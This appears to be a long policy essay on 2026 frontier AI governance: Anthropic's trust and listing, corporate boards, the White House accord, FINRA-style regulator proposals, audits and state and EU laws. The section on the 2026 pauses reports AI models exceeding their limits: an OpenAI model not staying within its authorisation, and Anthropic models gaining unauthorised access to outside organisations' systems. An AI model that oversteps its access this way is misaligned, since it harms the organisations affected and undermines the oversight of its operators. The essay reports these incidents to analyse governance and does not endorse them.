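Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders received a single share before the sale that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. Before the listing, investors could fill one board seat themselves. Ordinary shareholders can still vote for three of the seven directors, but the founders can outvote them.

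Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from some independence rules. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the board's chair, on the committee that nominates directors. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, making it harder for an outside buyer to replace them quickly.

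The trust has less control over individual models than its board seats might suggest. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a model's risk assessment and plans are adequate. Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) describes the main exception. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can stop company decisions, which is true in some cases.

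This is a sensible place to require outside approval, because a company under pressure can always point to a less careful competitor. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. If it objected to an ordinary release, it would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with others who would. Sharma adds that one of the trust's four seats has additional approval requirements, so the trust may not be able to change its majority on its own.

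The listing made public the agreement that sets out the trustees' powers and who can enforce them. Outside shareholders who want to sue over a breach must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. At the offer price, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. This could protect the company if the trust strayed from its purpose, but it could equally stop the trust from blocking a release that the founders badly wanted.

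Sharma wants every board to ask its finance chief what delaying a model by 90 days would cost. Anthropic could probably pay its bills for that long, since customers would keep paying for older models. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which should bring in roughly $79 billion more. Future funding is a greater concern, because Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

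On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The trustees write a closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a report the company plans to publish every year. The commentary would be a natural place for them to say if he broke that promise, though it appears in a company publication.

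### Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia

The other four companies have no separate charity or trust to choose directors. At three of them, one or two founders can decide any shareholder vote.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, giving them together about half of all votes. Neither runs the company day to day. At Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, a Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to continue developing or releasing a model, and another council focuses on extreme risks. Both councils consist of insiders, and their advice does not bind Alphabet's directors.

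Zuckerberg has less than 15 per cent of Meta's shares but more than half of the votes, according to Weinberg. He is also chairman and chief executive, so the directors who are supposed to supervise him keep their seats only as long as he wants them. Shareholders spent years putting forward proposals on children's safety that could not pass without his support. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The shareholders had identified this risk, though they might have been wrong about the remedy.

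SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026, when it raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its directors oversee rockets and satellites as well as xAI's models, so they must divide their time between the risks from AI and other risks that can kill people. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the *Caremark* cases do not automatically apply to its board.

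Nvidia is the most conventional of the six. Each share has one vote, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4 per cent. Ordinary investors could therefore replace its directors, but they have little reason to want a slowdown, because Nvidia develops some models but makes most of its money by selling chips to the other developers. Nvidia and Alphabet also bought shares in Anthropic, a fellow signatory of the accord, in a private sale alongside the listing.

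### Who decided the pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped its most capable models from using tools in most training and testing, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

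Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security.

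The companies' rules suggest that executives made these decisions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered any of OpenAI's pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Anthropic's policy gives the equivalent decisions to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and it is also not publicly known what its board or trust did. Zuckerberg described Meta's delay as the company's decision, but because he runs the company and controls its shareholder votes, this reveals little about the board's role.

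The pauses are good evidence that executives will sometimes delay valuable work after a serious incident. They don't show how strong the boards are, because a board's power to stop a model matters most when the executives want to release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". By that standard, OpenAI's committee has yet to demonstrate its authority, since it has not publicly been known to halt a release against management's wishes.

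### How outsiders rate safety governance

Stelling and colleagues of the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from aviation, nuclear power, finance and other industries. The scores depended on how much each framework committed the company to do. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

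The widest gap between typical and best practice was in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20 per cent, but a company that matched the best score on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. Most frameworks did not make clear who made final decisions or held a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer. Banks have had these arrangements for years, so companies could adopt them without new research.

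The scores measure written promises. A company might do more than its framework requires, or it might publish an excellent framework and ignore it. Similarly, Silicon Valley Bank's directors hardly used their formal reporting lines. Scoring also involves judgement, although SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores so that others could check them. The assessment dates from 2025, before the pauses and the listings.

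The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, tries to assess more than the documents. For its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C-, and Meta and xAI a D. The two assessments used different methods, but both ranked Anthropic first and neither gave it a high mark.

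### Proposals for stronger boards

Carter (2026) argues in a law review note, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, that voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's cannot withstand the commercial pressure on AI companies. Carter wants Delaware to create a new legal form, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", based on Germany's two-board system. One board would manage the company, and a technical oversight board would supervise how it develops its models. The law would require each AI system to pass set checks, or "gates", during development.

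A technical board with legal powers would have some advantages over OpenAI's board of 2023. Its members could refuse to approve one model without dismissing anyone, so employees would have less reason to revolt. They would also know about a launch in advance. But the technical board would add little if the same founder or investors chose both it and the board of directors, and a company that disliked the new corporate form might incorporate in another state. The technical board would also have no authority over competitors, which could release their own models while it was still checking its company's model.

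Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller first step that a company could take without a new law. The company would name the person responsible for each important decision, record any objections before that person decides, and publish a summary. It would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. Someone whose pay does not depend on the release should challenge the decisions, and the public record should show how many changed as a result. They base the proposal on a review of fifty older mechanisms, such as the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, but have not tested it at an AI company.

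Sharma proposes that a board's directors decide in advance who can pause a release, what has to change before work resumes, and who can override the pause. Anyone who overrides it should have to write down the reasons before the release. If executives bypass a safeguard, Sharma wants the responsible board committee to be told promptly and the executives to face clear consequences.

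## Central bodies for AI: the White House accord, the proposals and the laws

A stronger board at one company would still leave its competitors free to release whatever they liked. In 2026 the United States had no permanent body that could set one rule for all of them, so the federal government improvised. In June President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. But when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

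So officials could stop a model without a new law, but companies' directors could not know in advance what would lead officials to do so. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the administration was blocking releases on "unspecified criteria".

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, each company promised four layers of control:

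- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and prevent models from getting into systems they should not reach.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

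The accord's arrangement resembles the three lines of defence at banks. But a bank's risk committee also has to satisfy examiners, whereas nobody oversees the committee that the accord describes.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, by Kanchwala, states that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase Duball's report for the privacy association IAPP quotes in its headline. The accord's text says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". President Biden used the same method in 2023, when he obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies.

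Existing law may give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise to consumers as deception. In a *Caremark* case, directors who have read an auditor's warning can't easily claim they never heard about the problem. A board committee therefore has a legal reason to act on a bad report, but also a reason to prefer mildly worded reports.

On 3 December the six companies met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA, a Singapore broadcaster:

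| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply. That leaves time for an auditor to help improve a weak standard, but each company could also write one it already meets. The wording is least firm on the board committees. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, but at Meta and SpaceX a committee's independence will depend partly on the controlling founder.

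The signatories also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", which would help if the meetings produced a common standard. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### What the task force can compel

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members.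 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it then had 120 days to report to Trump, so the report is due in mid-February 2027. The report will cover the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers to assess cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

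The task force can recommend and coordinate, but it has no reported power to compel companies to act. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force agreed at its first meeting to develop ways for AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches and hacks, and that it discussed no new laws or rules. The charter proposes examining whether such notification should be legally required. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning to the laboratories: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." But any punishment would have to come from an agency using its existing powers, such as Ferguson's FTC. The task force plans a committee to coordinate the FTC with the Justice Department.

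In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor suggested a more complete arrangement, in which outside auditors could report to company boards while government officials kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce the law. That would give the United States two working tiers of oversight, but Kupor was describing a possibility, and the government would need people able to check the auditors' work.

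Democrats have criticised the task force because Congress did not authorise it. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy, and a later president could dissolve it. Most of the state planning commissions of 1972 lost their influence even though they had a basis in federal law.

### How the brokerage industry regulates itself

During the summer the administration had considered something much closer to a regulator. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA is funded by its members, writes rules for them, examines them, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

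The SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can add to them or delete from them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

FINRA therefore has legal powers that the nuclear industry's INPO lacks. It can put a firm out of business, rather than just embarrass a chief executive in front of his peers as INPO can. Congress has set up bodies like FINRA for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

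### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Thomas, a recent Harvard Law School graduate who once worked at the White House budget office, proposed a regulatory organization for AI modeled on FINRA in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded "frontier AI regulatory organization" under an agency such as the Commerce Department, with independent directors and industry representatives on its board. The organization could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances.

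The regulator Google proposes would at first mostly check procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework that covered internal governance, and outside auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also have to attest to the regulator that it had followed the framework. Audits would test the models themselves only after the regulator had agreed on technical standards.

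Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), he wanted independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. Companies would voluntarily submit models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model sold in the United States. Rivals including Elon Musk and Sam Altman called the proposal thoughtful.

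Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. The SEC has unmatched experience supervising bodies like FINRA, but it has no expertise in biological weapons or hacking. The accord Trump signed in September was much lighter and created no regulator.

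### Thomas's design

Thomas supplies the details that Google and Hassabis mostly left open. Thomas would require any American company to join if it has a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations), a threshold that only a handful of models exceed. Because this threshold measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do, the supervising agency would eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas gives this job to the agency because existing members could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

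Members would elect the industry's governors instead of each appointing one, so no single company could use its own seat to push for rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years. A committee with an independent majority would nominate each new independent governor, who would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto the choice.

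Thomas wants approval from both groups so that companies will respect the independent governors, but this requirement also lets the industry reject anyone it expects to be troublesome. That risk is greater than at FINRA, because a handful of AI developers can agree on a candidate much more easily than 3,000 brokerages can. California's university council of 1960 had a worse version of this problem.

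The body's technical staff would write its rules, and the agency would have to approve them. The agency could also set a deadline for a rule on a particular subject and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas combined two existing arrangements here. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard but can't impose consequences for a poor one, whereas the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules itself. The industry would probably rather write a reasonable rule than wait for the government's.

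Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the company's own staff would use them. A separate group of examiners would audit how companies selected data, trained models and monitored them after release. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem. A company could appeal a formal decision to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the agency would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use.

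The design also gives safety staff inside the companies some protection. Each developer would name safety officers, who would meet as a committee that could report directly to the industry body's board. An officer might need a licence from the body to approve a test. An executive who wanted a dangerous model approved would then be asking the officer to risk losing that licence as well as their job.

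Thomas would pay for all this by charging companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The budget would have to be large because skilled AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. The levy would make the body less dependent on any one developer, but Google, which is both a developer and a major supplier of computing power, would still collect much of the money from its customers.

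A full version needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets companies cooperate on national defence without breaching antitrust rules. Developers could then agree on testing guidelines under government sponsorship. This might help the accord's signatories, whose own standards meetings have no antitrust protection.

### Who can dismiss the regulator

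For decades, Congress tried to keep some agencies independent by letting presidents remove their leaders only for misconduct or neglect. According to Thomas, the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose from Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner. The Federal Reserve may be an exception.

This changes the choice between a public regulator and an industry one. A president could now dismiss the commissioners of a new AI agency, despite their fixed terms, for blocking a favoured company's model or for failing to block an opponent's. Such an agency would once have seemed the obvious way to protect safety decisions from politics. Thomas concludes that the industry body's board would be more independent, because its governors would not be government officials and the president could not remove them.

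The argument has a weakness, because private bodies can't exercise public power without government review, and the president would control the agency doing the reviewing. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Under Thomas's plan, the supervising agency would also approve the industry body's budget and could veto its governors, so a president who could not dismiss the board might still obstruct it.

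Thomas would limit this by restricting the subjects on which the agency could edit rules, requiring it to explain its changes, and letting courts review them. These limits would at least make political pressure slower and more visible, because a president can't simply dismiss a private board.

### The case against an AI FINRA

FINRA's critics say that it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that large brokerages might find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but did not use it on any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases and earns money from disputes with brokers, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. Even allowing for SLCG's financial interest, it is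 surprising that FINRA labeled none.

Thomas replies that capture threatens every regulator, and that companies will want examiners to scrutinise their rivals. This is partly right. A company that has paid for expensive safeguards has good reason to report a competitor that hasn't. But it has no such reason when every company finds the same safeguard inconvenient, which is when the public most needs a regulator.

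In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took before the 2008 crisis from the companies whose debt they rated. They propose using only neutral money to write safety standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and research institutions and civil-society groups would run the tests. Companies would sign multiyear agreements to provide money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

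Their proposal would make the people writing the standards more independent, but it depends on finding someone else to pay. Those people would also still need to understand how the newest models work, and most of that expertise is inside the companies.

Security is another problem. An organisation with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its test results would themselves be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts in government, want rules for classified findings in place before the first one appears.

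Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research nonprofit, objected to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. He accepted the practical argument for it but wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the tests mandatory. The example of FINRA supports his point, since a brokerage that dislikes a rule can't leave FINRA and keep its customers.

### A public evaluator

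Thomas admits that Congress could give a public regulator most of the same advantages, including industry funding and high salaries, but he doubts that it would. Two proposals still favor government testing, though they differ on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give central oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that already tests some models. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The company would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

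OpenAI argues that governments should set the rules for AI, but that developers should remain responsible for releases and no single institution should be a gatekeeper. Publicity might work in some cases, because a board would find it hard to approve a model after a federal laboratory had published a serious warning. Publicity worked for some of the state charity boards, but not for California's higher education commission.

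The deadline also makes the scheme depend on CAISI's budget. An understaffed office would miss more deadlines, so companies would face fewer checks. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic.

ARI would give the government much more power. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework, and its examiners would test models and inspect companies from the start. The blueprint models these inspections on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. Each company would have to name an officer responsible for its framework and report every quarter on how far AI systems were automating its own research.

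In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force during a fast hearing, but only for a fixed period. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent.

An emergency order could stop a model against the wishes of the company's directors, which OpenAI's proposal deliberately avoids. The obvious danger is political misuse, since the officials would serve a president who could dismiss them. ARI proposes to address this by naming the responsible offices in the law and sending the dispute to a judge. That is better than the informal pressure of the summer, when companies had to negotiate with officials, though even a three-day stop could be expensive for a company whose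 customers depend on the model.

The Federal Reserve is also a mixed example, because its examiners were slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank. The power to issue a 72-hour order helps only if officials are willing to use it.

| Design | Who writes the standards | Who checks the company | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | The companies | An auditor the company hires | No |
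| Google | An industry body under a federal agency | Outside auditors | Not explicitly |
| Thomas | An industry body, with an agency's approval | The industry body's examiners | Yes, if the model fails its tests |
| OpenAI | Congress and CAISI | CAISI and outside auditors | No |
| ARI | A government regulator | Government examiners, perhaps with private help later | Yes, but a court must soon agree |

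Anthropic also published a federal proposal in June. According to Thomas, whether its rules covered a company would depend on the company's finances as well as its models.

### What an auditor would check

Almost every design relies on outside auditors, but their jobs would differ. The easiest job is checking whether a company follows its own rules. Google's proposal starts with this check, which auditors would do by reading a standard set of documents. The company could correct faults before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to the industry regulator.

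Confidentiality protects trade secrets, and a chance to correct mistakes gives companies a reason to cooperate. But an AI company could pass an audit of this kind by following a weak framework perfectly, so the audit can give false comfort, as Mid Staffordshire's ratings did.

It is harder to judge whether the framework is good enough. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from June (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would give that job to licensed private organisations. They would assess the company's governance as well as its safety framework, so they could cite a passive board as an audit finding. Obernolte is a Republican and Trahan a Democrat, which gives the draft more political weight than a proposal from one party.

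The draft also defines adequacy for the auditors. A company must reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The draft counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a biological attack. That is a political judgement about how much danger the public should accept, and accountants and engineers have no special authority to make it.

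ARI would keep this judgement with the government and let private auditors check only whether companies follow their frameworks. These audits would begin only once enough qualified auditors exist, because ARI sees no healthy market for them yet. Companies would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and the auditors would be paid from it. The regulator would limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer and require auditors to rotate. In the last stage, it would choose one of each company's two auditors.

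The accord, by contrast, lets each company hire its own auditor. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but a public board created after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 oversees those auditors. No equivalent federal body oversees AI auditors, though California passed laws in autumn 2026 to set up a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring.

Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks well. Models soon master the tests that researchers devise, and a result for one version may not apply to an updated one. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and monitoring instead of a single test result, and would say openly that early findings are provisional. Directors should treat a clean audit as provisional too.

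Who receives the auditor's report may matter as much as its contents. The findings go to a board committee under the accord and to the industry regulator under Google's plan. An auditor who reported to both would make it harder for a chief executive to keep bad news from either, a safeguard that Peach Bottom's directors did not have.

### Rules that already bind developers

The European Union may have the strongest powers over these companies' models. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe.

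A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, each company should assign responsibility for overseeing the largest risks, managing them, monitoring how well managers do so, and giving the board independent assurance. A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, can handle the oversight. The code also calls for outside evaluators to test models, with some exceptions.

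This is close to the accord's four layers, but backed by a regulator. Companies can comply with the act without signing the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act, and the Commission has to assess whatever arrangements the company makes instead.

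California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and how they use outside assessors. It does not require an annual audit or a special board committee. Developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must normally share those reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This modest rule could help a board as dependent on its managers as Silicon Valley Bank's was, because it gives directors some information that managers might prefer to keep to themselves.

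New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires companies to publish a framework, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, will oversee the act. Like California's law, it relies mainly on disclosure and lets companies decide how their directors organise the work.

The third state law, Illinois's SB 315, goes further on outside checks by requiring safety audits, as Crowell & Moring notes. Auditors can give an Illinois company's board evidence that does not come from its managers, but the value of that evidence will depend on what the auditors have to examine and who pays them.

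ARI criticises the state laws for requiring companies to publish frameworks without ensuring the frameworks are adequate. Defenders of the laws can reply that publication had to come first, because nobody could compare the companies' promises while they were private. SB 53 also makes it expensive to break a published promise, though a company may respond by promising less.

OpenAI calls the three laws a foundation for federal legislation. It wants Congress to add annual audits of companies' internal controls and governance, and then override state laws on the same risks. With a single federal rule, companies would not have to prepare several versions of the same report, but states could not act if that rule proved weak. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. ARI would let a company satisfy a state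 rule by following a federal one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Illinois could then keep requiring its audits until Congress passed an equally strict requirement.

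## What changes when the overseen institutions compete for profit

The proposals for overseeing frontier developers all borrow from older systems, but none of those systems closely resembles the AI industry. The table compares them.

| Case | Owner | Do the institutions compete? | Who appoints the boards | What the central body can compel | How the division held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
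| American public universities | The states | For students, grants and prestige | Usually the governor | In California, only data; in Florida, a new choice of president | California's universities went round the commission until it lost its funding |
| Federal Reserve | Member banks, with few of an owner's rights | No | Member banks elect six directors of each Reserve Bank, and the Board appoints three | Interest rates, and the removal of Reserve Bank officers | Failed in the early 1930s; has mostly held since Congress gave the centre the last word |
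| English foundation trusts | The state | For patients, mostly at fixed prices | Elected governors, unless Parliament gives the job to the health secretary | Removal of a trust's directors | Failed at Mid Staffordshire, where each body relied on another's assurance |
| Nuclear plants | Mostly investors | Little before the late 1990s, more since | Shareholders | The regulator can close a plant; the industry institute has no legal powers | The institute's warnings had little effect at Peach Bottom until the regulator closed the plant |
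| Banks | Investors | Yes | Shareholders | Limits on growth, removal of directors, closure | Failed at Silicon Valley Bank; worked, slowly, at Wells Fargo |
| Frontier developers | Investors, with founders in control of most | Yes | Founders, other shareholders, a trust or a foundation | Nothing under the White House accord; fines and withdrawal of models in Europe | Too early to judge |

A state that owns its universities can influence them through money and appointments even when its coordinating board is weak. A government has neither kind of influence over private banks, so it gives supervisors strong legal powers. American AI developers, like banks, have private owners and strong rivals, but the accord gives its central body less power than California's commission, which could at least demand data.

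Competition is not always harmful. It seems to have done English hospitals less harm, and perhaps some good, once central government fixed their prices. American nuclear reactors became no more dangerous when their owners began to compete. AI is a harder case because a developer that skips a test may gain customers at once, while other people may suffer most of the harm if something goes wrong later.

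### Two developers and a safety test

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model. Each can hold it for safety tests or ship it now. The table gives their profits in invented units.

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 13 |
| **A ships** | A earns 13, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If only one of two rival companies releases its product, it takes customers from the other. If both release, neither gains an advantage, and both are harmed by the accidents and lost trust that follow.

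If B holds, A earns 13 by shipping and 10 by holding. If B ships, A earns 7 by shipping and 5 by holding. A's board therefore earns more for the company by shipping in either case, and B's board faces the same choice. Both ship and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Better directors would not solve the problem. Independent directors help when executives want something that is bad for the company, such as a bonus for reckless growth. In this example, shipping is good for the company, so a well-informed and perfectly loyal board would still approve it.

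Suppose a central body fines any company it catches shipping an untested model. The expected cost of shipping is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Shipping gains a company 3 if its rival holds and 2 if its rival ships, so holding is better in both cases once the expected cost exceeds 3. This requires a penalty above 10 if the chance of detection is 30 per cent, but only above 5 if it is 60 per cent.

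A penalty that is slightly too small can be unfair as well as ineffective. If its expected cost is 2.5, a company will still ship when its rival holds, because it gets 10.5 instead of 10, but will hold when its rival ships, because it gets 5 instead of 4.5. One company can therefore end up shipping and getting 10.5 while the other holds and gets 5, so the careful company bears most of the cost of the rule.

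Existing penalties may be far too small to deter violations. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the expected cost is $300,000, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every eight minutes. Europe's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million for the same company, or an expected cost of $180 million. That is a little over three days' revenue, and an early release might easily be worth more. An order to withdraw the model would probably frighten the board more than the fine, much as Wells Fargo found a limit on its growth harder to ignore than a single payment.

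The example also assumes that the companies make this choice only once. Suppose they face it again with every new model, and each threatens to ship untested from then on if the other ever does. A company that ships untested gains 3 now and loses 3 in every later round. Holding is then worthwhile for both if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threat works only if each company can see whether its rival did the tests, so an inspector could help even without a power to fine. Similarly, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. But if one company thinks a few months' lead could decide the whole contest, it has little reason to care about later rounds.

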